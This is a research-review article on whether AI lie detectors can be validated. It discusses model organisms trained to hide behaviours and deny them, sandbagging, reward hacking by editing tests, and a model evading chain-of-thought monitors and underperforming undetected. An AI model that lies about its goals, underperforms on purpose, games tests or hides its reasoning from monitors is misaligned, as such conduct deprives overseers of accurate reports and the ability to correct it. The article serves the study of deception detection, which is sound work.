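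Nobody has established how high a model must score to count as believing something. Even a model that firmly holds the belief would not score 100 percent, because many of the questions allow a natural answer that does not depend on the user's gender. Still, there is much stronger evidence for a belief that affects a translation than for one that appears only when a researcher asks about it.

### Reading the chain of thought

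Many recent models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. This text can provide direct evidence of a lie. The model that hid the user's gender wrote that it knew she was female and that it should deny knowing. Cooney and colleagues kept an answer as an example of lying only if the reasoning contained a clear sign of what the model believed.

Smith and colleagues agree that when a model writes that it intends to deceive, its answer can generally be labelled a lie. But they object that a researcher who relies on the chain of thought will label as honest every lie that the model does not write about. She then cannot tell whether a method detects lies or only talk about lying. The chain of thought also does not always faithfully describe how the model reached its answer. Cooney and colleagues had trained their models on reasoning text as well as answers, so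 the models might have learned to recite the belief, which was one reason for the translation test.

How much a model's written reasoning reveals about its honesty depends on how often the model writes down an intention to deceive when it lies. Suppose, as an invented example, that it never writes down such an intention when it answers honestly. If it does so in 80 percent of its lies, reasoning without a stated intention to deceive multiplies the odds that the answer was honest by five. If it does so in only 40 percent, the odds rise by a factor of about 1.7. In that case the reasoning is only weak evidence of honesty, much as a normal medical examination of a child is only weak evidence that no abuse occurred.

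In 2025, Smith and colleagues thought labels from the chain of thought were sound for the models of the time, which struggled to carry out complicated deception without writing it down. They expected this to change if models could do more reasoning without writing, learned to hide messages in ordinary text, or stopped reasoning in words.

The evidence already seems to be getting weaker. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra is less "monitorable" than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to write anything incriminating there. When OpenAI pushed it to evade its monitors, Astra could underperform on purpose without being caught, and it sometimes escaped detection during sabotage tasks.

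These results come mostly from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, so they show what Astra can do, not how often it does it. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding coded reasoning in unrelated text, and thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. OpenAI's other tests suggest that Astra breaks safety rules less often than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But if the flags depended on the chain of thought, a model that revealed less there would receive fewer flags without behaving any better.

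OpenAI concluded that researchers need ways of auditing models that go beyond the chain of thought. Tomek Korbak of OpenAI, quoted by the technology news site The Stack, wrote that chain-of-thought monitoring "has no good substitute now" and that its decline deeply worries him.

### Easier targets and real behaviour

Researchers can simplify the problem by looking for statements that a model knows to be false, whether or not it intends to deceive. Such examples are easier to collect, and the method would still catch a model that deceives by stating falsehoods. Smith and colleagues consider this promising, but the same difficulties apply. A trained reflex may produce a falsehood, a prompt may change what the model believes, and it is unclear whether a line of fiction is a false statement.

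Smith and colleagues are more hopeful about studying models that take actions. If a coding model edits a test so that its faulty program passes, and then reports that the program works, the edit is evidence independent of the report, like a video in an abuse case. But the edit does not show that the model understood its report to be misleading, and real tasks allow more innocent explanations than simple experiments do. In November 2025, they also thought it quite possible that models did not yet deceive strategically in ordinary use.

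Smith and colleagues leave open whether a detector developed on simple lies would also work on sophisticated ones, but they argue that nobody can check without some reliably labeled sophisticated lies. Developers would need that check before pausing a model's release in response to a detector's alarm.

### Is there a belief to find?

Some critics think it is a mistake to look for beliefs in language models at all. Bender and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", which stitch together likely sequences of words without reference to meaning. Shanahan argued that a bare language model only models which words tend to follow others. It may contain knowledge, but only as an encyclopedia does, and we don't say that an encyclopedia believes what is printed in it.

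Levinstein and Herrmann reject these arguments, which assume that a system whose task is to predict text cannot be using a model of the world to do it. Much text is about the world, so a system that keeps track of what is true may predict it better. Whether language models track truth in this way is mostly a question for experiments. Goldstein and Levinstein similarly reject the claim that models rely only on memorised text and shallow shortcuts.

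Levinstein and Herrmann doubt that researchers can yet measure a language model's beliefs. A model asked about its beliefs may produce a reasonable reply without examining its internal state. Researchers can also watch what a person buys or avoids, but a model's behaviour is mostly text.

Examining a model's internal activity isn't enough to establish what it believes, either. Researchers can train an activation probe, a simple classifier that reads this activity, to separate true statements from false ones. But the probe may instead learn to recognise statements that are both true and commonly believed, which will fit the training examples just as well. When Levinstein and Herrmann added "not" to the kind of sentence the probes had been trained on, the probes they tested usually did worse than chance.

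Another method looks for internal signals that behave logically, so that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1. This does not single out truth either. If x is a statement and c means that it is commonly believed, then:

P(x and c) + P(not x or not c) = 1

A signal that tracks "true and commonly believed" passes the test as well as one that tracks truth. Even a signal that predicts the truth perfectly might not be a belief. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. He can forecast prices correctly by reversing everything the uncle says, but those forecasts are not the beliefs of the uncle, who buys shares according to his own. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, therefore propose that to count as belief-like, an internal signal should be mostly accurate, coherent and uniform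 across subjects, and the model should use it.

Smith and colleagues borrow a more relaxed view from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A system has a belief to the extent that treating it as an agent with that belief predicts what it does. On this view, the feminine verb in the translation is good evidence of a belief, and researchers don't have to find that belief inside the model or settle whether the model has a mind.

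This answers the sceptics in practice, but it makes the problem of ground truth worse in one respect. We can infer what people or animals believe from what they do because we know roughly what they want, but we often know neither the beliefs nor the goals of a model. Several combinations of beliefs and goals may predict the same answers, and Smith and colleagues accept that there may be no fact about which one is right. In a child abuse case, something definite happened, even if nobody can find out what. But a model that says the Earth is round as an assistant and flat as a flat-earther may have no single belief against which to judge both answers. Von Klinski and colleagues can label the second answer a lie only because they have decided to treat the assistant's answer as the model's belief.

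## Can an AI lie detector be validated when the model's beliefs are uncertain?

To test a lie detector, researchers need answers labelled as lies or as honest, but labelling them is difficult when researchers are uncertain what the model believes. In June 2026, Cooney and colleagues tried to reduce this uncertainty by building models whose beliefs they could check, and tested four detectors on them.

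How certain the labels must be depends on what the detector is for. Cooney and colleagues describe a weak and a strong hope for lie detectors. Under the weak hope, a detector is one of several tools for finding misbehaviour, and it helps even if it reacts only to something that tends to accompany lying. Researchers can test it on any model that misbehaves in a known way. Under the strong hope, a detector would support the claim, for example, that there is less than a 5 percent chance that a model believes it has a goal of escaping its developer's control. To test a detector for this use, researchers need models that believe the opposite of what they say.

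### What earlier test models believed

Cooney and colleagues first looked for such models among the seven existing families of model organisms. In three of the families, the developers had checked only behaviour. Models in one family, for example, answer like a weaker model unless the prompt contains a password. Their bad answers show that the training worked, but not that the models know they could do better. Taylor and colleagues, who trained another of the three families to underperform, wrote that their models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging", meaning underperforming on purpose.

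Other developers had some evidence of what their models believed. One team trained a model to give hints about a secret word that never appeared in the training data. The hints pointed to the right word, which suggests that the model had worked out the word, but Cooney and colleagues think it may only have learned which hints go together. Some of the best evidence came from a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Marks and colleagues trained to exploit biases in the program that scored its answers. The model also exploited biases that they had kept out of its training.

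A model may have been lying even if there is no evidence that it believed otherwise, just as an unconfirmed accusation may be true. But without that evidence, earlier results are hard to interpret. A detector that failed on these models may have been poor, or there may have been no lies to detect.

Asking a model is not a safe way to find out what it believes. Many of the earlier organisms were versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Cooney and colleagues asked the ordinary version, which had been given no hidden goal, 22 yes-or-no questions about its goals and training. It gave four false confessions, including that it had a hidden objective. They also asked it about four bad habits that other researchers had trained into test models, such as inventing citations. It falsely confessed to these habits on 17.5 to 20 percent of the questions, while two of Alibaba's Qwen models did so on at most 2.5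 percent. A researcher who labels Llama by its confessions will therefore make the same kind of mistake as a field researcher who trusts every confession in a police file.

### Thirteen models with something to hide

Cooney and colleagues trained Qwen 3.5 and Qwen 3.6 to show and deny each of seven hidden behaviours. They dropped one of the 14 combinations because the model did not lie consistently. Two of the behaviours involve secretly assuming the user's gender, and a third is giving wrong answers to maths questions in English but not in other languages. The other four come from an earlier collection, AuditBench, and include praising the work of Anthropic researchers uncritically and steering users away from harming animals.

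They then questioned each model about its own secret and about things it was not hiding. For example, they asked a gender model whether it knew the user's gender, and whether it knew the user's age or hair colour. The model denied knowing any of these, but only the denial about gender was a lie, so a detector could not succeed just by recognising denials.

The researchers' main check on belief was the chain-of-thought filter described earlier, and they also used tests such as the French translations. For the maths model, they disguised the mathematics in word puzzles like those a hedge fund might set in an interview. On 94 percent of the unfamiliar maths questions, the model reasoned about underperforming.

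They ran these extra tests only on the gender and maths models. For seven of the 13 models, those from AuditBench, the evidence of belief is the kind of reasoning text that the researchers had trained the models to write.

### Four detectors

The first detector is a judge, another language model (GPT-5.5 Pro). It reads the conversation and the chain of thought, but not the instructions, and rates its confidence that the answer is a lie from 0 to 10. A rating of 8 or more counts as a detection.

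The other three do not rely on reading the reasoning:

- The Apollo probe, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced in 2025, is an activation probe trained on the model's activity while it completes factual statements under instructions to be honest or deceptive.
- The Did-You-Lie probe, which Cooney and colleagues developed, asks the model whether it lied in its last message and reads its activity as it answers yes or no.
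- The unrelated-questions classifier, based on work by Pacchiardi and colleagues, asks 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the answer and looks at how strongly the model leans towards yes or no on each.

For these three, Cooney and colleagues set the threshold so that each would flag 1 percent of answers to ordinary requests. They tested all four on prompted lies about trivia, then on the trained models. The table gives medians, except for the judge on prompted lies, where it gives the figures for the two original Qwen models.

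| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained models | Area under the curve, prompted lies | Area under the curve, trained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| Chain-of-thought judge | 0.97 and 0.95 | 0.82 | – | – |

The area under the curve, which Welle also used, does not depend on the threshold. By this measure, the Apollo probe still ranked a lie above an honest answer about three times in four, although its balanced accuracy was near chance. The probe therefore failed partly because its threshold, set on ordinary answers, did not suit these models.

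### Did the detectors fail, or the labels?

The formula for wrongly labelled witness statements also applies here. Suppose a detector is as good on trained lies as on prompted ones, and some of the labelled lies are really sincere denials. About half of the labelled lies would have to be sincere for the Did-You-Lie probe to fall from 0.81 to 0.65, and about 94 percent for the Apollo probe to fall from 0.85 to 0.52. The translation and maths tests make the second figure hard to believe, so wrong labels cannot be the main reason for the Apollo probe's failure.

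Cooney and colleagues also gave the original Qwen 3.5 model the gender secret as an instruction instead of training it in. The model had just been told the user's gender, so there was little doubt about what it knew. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions still did no better than chance (0.50 and 0.51), so they fail on this kind of lie even when the labels are good.

The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the same test, so Cooney and colleagues attribute its later drop to the training. But the training may have either made the lies harder to detect or given the models weaker beliefs than an instruction does, in which case their answers were less clearly lies.

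The judge's 0.82 has a different problem, which Cooney and colleagues acknowledge. The filter kept only lies whose reasoning revealed the belief, and the judge reads that reasoning. Suppose, for illustration, that a model reveals its belief in 60 of 100 lies, and that the judge catches 54 of those but only 4 of the other 40. The filter removes the 40, so the judge's measured hit rate is 90 percent, although it would catch only 58 of the original 100. The judge did poorly on prompted lies by Llama 3.3 70B, which does not write out its reasoning in this way, with a balanced accuracy of 0.53.

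In tests of prompted lying across 31 models, all four detectors tended to do better on more capable models. This gives some support to the weak hope, but it does not show that the same trend would hold for trained lies.

### A threshold that changed a headline

A detector's reported accuracy can be wrong even when every label is right. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the Apollo probe caught at least 96 percent of lies while flagging only 1 percent of honest answers. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this result only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code.

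The probe scores each token (a word or part of a word), and the method averages these scores to get one for the whole answer. The threshold should therefore be the level that 1 percent of ordinary answers exceed. The code instead pooled tokens from all the answers and used the level that 1 percent of tokens exceeded. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2 percent of the lies in the role-playing test, down from 96 percent. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had warned that small changes to the method could greatly affect how many lies the probe caught.

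### Liars' Bench

Kretschmar and colleagues published a larger test set, Liars' Bench, in 2025. According to *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026), it contains 72,863 lies and honest answers from four models in seven settings. Its labels, like MASK's, are based on the model's neutral answers.

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes a setting in which a user asks whether a statement is true, and the model has been instructed either to answer truthfully or to deceive. The instruction alone would be a poor label for whether the model lied, because models do not always obey. In the examples collected for *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), models told to lie failed to do so in 29 to 41 percent of cases. If researchers had labelled those answers as lies, even a perfect detector would have appeared to miss them.

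Kretschmar and colleagues found that probes trained on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions were near chance in most settings when the threshold allowed 1 percent of ordinary answers to be flagged. A judge model did best overall, but it could not detect lies in the setting where a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question that it has been shown to know. In Llama's answers, the sentence "I do not know the answer." appears as a lie 78 times and as the truth 112 times, so no one could tell the lies from the true answers by reading the reply.

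The same setting can also make a poor detector look good. Of Llama's 139 lies, 125 are denials of knowledge, and Al Zami and colleagues found that treating every denial as a lie gives an area under the curve of 0.916 without looking inside the model. Their own detector, built by comparing the model's activity when it played honest and deceptive characters, responded largely to the wording of a denial. When they compared only identical sentences, it did no better on Llama and Qwen than random directions in the models' activity.

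They then had the model give the same scripted denial after questions it could answer and after questions nobody could answer, such as private details of real places. A detector based on the difference in the model's activity between the two cases separated lies from identical honest denials on two of the four models and narrowly on a third. So models' activity may carry some information about whether they know an answer, but not enough for a dependable detector. When Al Zami and colleagues set thresholds that flagged 1 percent of honest answers, none of the six detectors they compared in this way caught half of the lies on any model.

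Cooney and colleagues also doubt some of the benchmark's labels. In another setting, a model chooses a wrong answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question after answering it correctly in harmless contexts. They had a model trained to help with any request check the Llama examples, and it disagreed with the answer marked correct in 13 percent of the honest examples and 34 percent of the lies. If every disagreement meant a wrong label, a perfect detector would have a balanced accuracy of only about 0.77. The real effect is probably smaller, because a model that sincerely believes a wrong answer still lies if it gives a different one under pressure.

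Developers have met the same difficulty in their own tests. Wang and colleagues, in a 2025 study on Anthropic's alignment research site, found that Apollo-style probes performed poorly on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They also ran their own version of the hazardous-question test on Claude Sonnet 3.7. Cooney and colleagues found its labels much cleaner, with 15 ambiguous questions but no clear errors. As Smith and colleagues note, xAI, the company behind Grok, adopted the MASK benchmark, whose labels are sometimes ambiguous, in its risk management framework.

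### Better results, and a disputed belief

The most encouraging later study is *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), which trained more complex probes on 163,016 conversations and tested them on seven of the organisms that Cooney and colleagues had built. The median area under the curve was 0.94, compared with 0.75 for the Did-You-Lie probe.

Part of the gain may come from how the lies were selected. Hollinsworth and colleagues again kept only lies that a chain-of-thought monitor had flagged, and in this comparison their probe used the model's activity over both the reasoning and the answer. When they removed the reasoning and asked the model whether it had responded truthfully, the median for the same seven organisms was 0.90. That is still a large improvement, so the probe was not relying only on the reasoning used to label the lies. But the test still included only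 lies that the model had admitted in its reasoning.

A detector with a high area under the curve can also miss most lies at a useful threshold. With thresholds that flagged at most 2 percent of honest answers, the probe caught a median of 40 percent of the lies across these seven organisms and an eighth organism that the team built. It caught 5 percent of the maths model's lies.

Hollinsworth and colleagues argued that the maths model may not have believed it had a hidden goal when they questioned it. One reason was that a different detector, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activity, also did worst on this model. The other was that the probe's area under the curve rose from 0.63 to 0.93 when they had the model answer a maths question in its usual deceptive way before questioning it.

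Their explanation is plausible, since a model might "know" that it underperforms only when it is doing mathematics, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. The second detector used the same internal activity as the probe, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The earlier maths answer raised the probe's score on all eight organisms, not just this one, so it may only have given the probe more to detect. The chain of thought also conflicts with the explanation, because the model wrote there that it was trained to underperform in English.

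When a model's beliefs are uncertain, a lie detector can disagree with the evidence of what the model believes, and nobody can tell which is wrong. The same problem arises when CBCA and a polygraph give opposite results. If researchers question the belief only when the detector appears to fail, they will remove its errors, keep its successes and overstate its accuracy. Hollinsworth and colleagues avoided the worst of this bias by keeping the maths model in their results.

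### The same faults as in witness research

Cooney and colleagues point out that showing a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection. A test can therefore include only lies that some method can already detect. Field studies of witness statements have a similar limit, since their confirmed group leaves out true accusations that nobody could confirm.

Cooney and colleagues ask whether a lie that several methods can reveal is also easier for a new method to detect. If so, detectors will look better on test models than on models that hide their beliefs well. Court files would have a similar bias if children who gave fuller accounts also left more evidence for the police to find.

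Strict selection of answers adds to the problem. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probes on questions about Chinese politics, which models developed in China often answer falsely. Another model rated how likely each answer was to contain a falsehood, and the researchers used only answers rated above 90 or below 10 out of 100. This excluded 81 to 92 percent of each model's answers, about the same share as the English and Italian witness studies discarded. The probes then reached an area under the curve of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model, but only on the clearest cases. The ratings also concerned whether an answer was false, not whether the model believed it to be false.

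A detector may also learn a feature that merely correlates with the labels, much as a CBCA score can reflect a child's age. Von Klinski and colleagues showed that this happens easily when each lie in a test comes with an instruction to play a role and each honest answer with a neutral instruction. They tested earlier probes on such pairs from Llama, then put both answers after the same role-playing instruction. The Did-You-Lie probe's area under the curve fell from 0.90 to 0.33, which means that it usually scored honest answers as more deceptive than lies. In another test, the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong one followed it. All but one of the earlier probes did worse than chance, which suggests that they had partly learned to detect disobedience.

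Their own probe, trained on examples that separate truth from obedience, scored 0.98 in the shared-instruction test. They had designed the training with these confusions in mind, and they expect others remain. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports a similar control, in which researchers inserted replies that stated nothing true or false. Probes could still detect which instruction the model had received, even though the replies contained no lies.

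### What AI researchers can do that courts cannot

A court cannot make a child forget an interview and start again, but researchers can put the same question to a fresh copy of a model as often as they like. In one of their tests, Hollinsworth and colleagues kept a question only if the model gave the same answer ten times out of ten without pressure. They then added a misleading hint and collected up to 16 answers to each question, some of which followed the hint and some of which did not.

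Researchers can also change one circumstance and leave everything else the same. Hollinsworth and colleagues built a model that secretly promotes a fictional company, Bird Labs, to business customers but not to free users. The two situations differ only in one line of the instructions. When asked, the model denies this goal to both groups, but the denial is a lie only to business customers. The probe caught 94 percent of the lies and flagged only 2 percent of the denials to free users.

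This is much better than what a field study can offer, because no court can compare the same child with and without the abuse. Still, the probe scored the honest free-tier denials higher than the model's other honest answers (an area under the curve of 0.75, where 0.5 would mean no difference). Some of its signal may come from the subject of the question rather than from the lie, or the model may retain a trace of the goal with free users too.

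Researchers can also plant the fact that the model is supposed to hide. They can examine the model's internal activity too, which has no equivalent in a witness. But these advantages do not settle what the model believes, and video cannot show that either.

AI researchers also lack real examples of the lies they worry about most, in which a highly capable model conceals its own aims, whereas field researchers at least study real accusations. Cooney and colleagues trained their model organisms on behaviour first produced by written instructions, so the lies may still resemble prompted ones, and they did not train the models to evade the detectors. They also warn that a capable model might recognise a test and lie more obviously there than in ordinary use. This would make the detector look better than it is, and a child witness has no comparable reason to do it.

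### Rules for a better test

Research on witness statements and polygraphs suggests several rules for testing AI lie detectors. Where no AI study is named, the rule is an inference from that research.

1. Researchers should fix the labels before they run the detector. If they later doubt a belief because the detector missed a lie, they should recheck an equal number of detected lies, and whoever does the checking should not know which are which.

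2. They should establish the belief from evidence that the detector does not read. A judge that reads the chain of thought needs lies confirmed in some other way, for example by a translation in the visible answer. Cooney and colleagues recognise this bias in their own test, and the translation questions are a start.

3. They should keep the answers that their filter rejects and publish the detector's scores on them, just as CBCA researchers could do with the statements they discard.

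4. They should check a random sample of the answers that the detector passes, as doctors can do with patients who test negative, and use it to estimate how many lies the detector missed.

5. They should match lies and honest answers for wording, subject and instructions. Al Zami and colleagues, von Klinski and colleagues, and Hollinsworth and colleagues all did part of this, and the first two found that detectors which had looked good then did much worse.

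6. They should set the threshold on honest answers separate from the test and report how many lies the detector catches at that threshold, along with how many honest answers it flags. The correction by Cooney and colleagues shows why they should also publish the code.

7. They should count models as well as answers. A thousand replies from one organism are more like a thousand interviews with one witness than interviews with a thousand witnesses. The 13 organisms that Cooney and colleagues built come from two closely related models, so the results may not carry over to others.

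8. They should include lies that are hard to verify. Researchers could train some models to reveal a belief in several ways and others in only one, then see whether detection gets worse as the evidence becomes thinner. Cooney and colleagues call for research on this relationship. If accuracy fell steeply, a good result on easily verified lies would say little about a model that reveals nothing.
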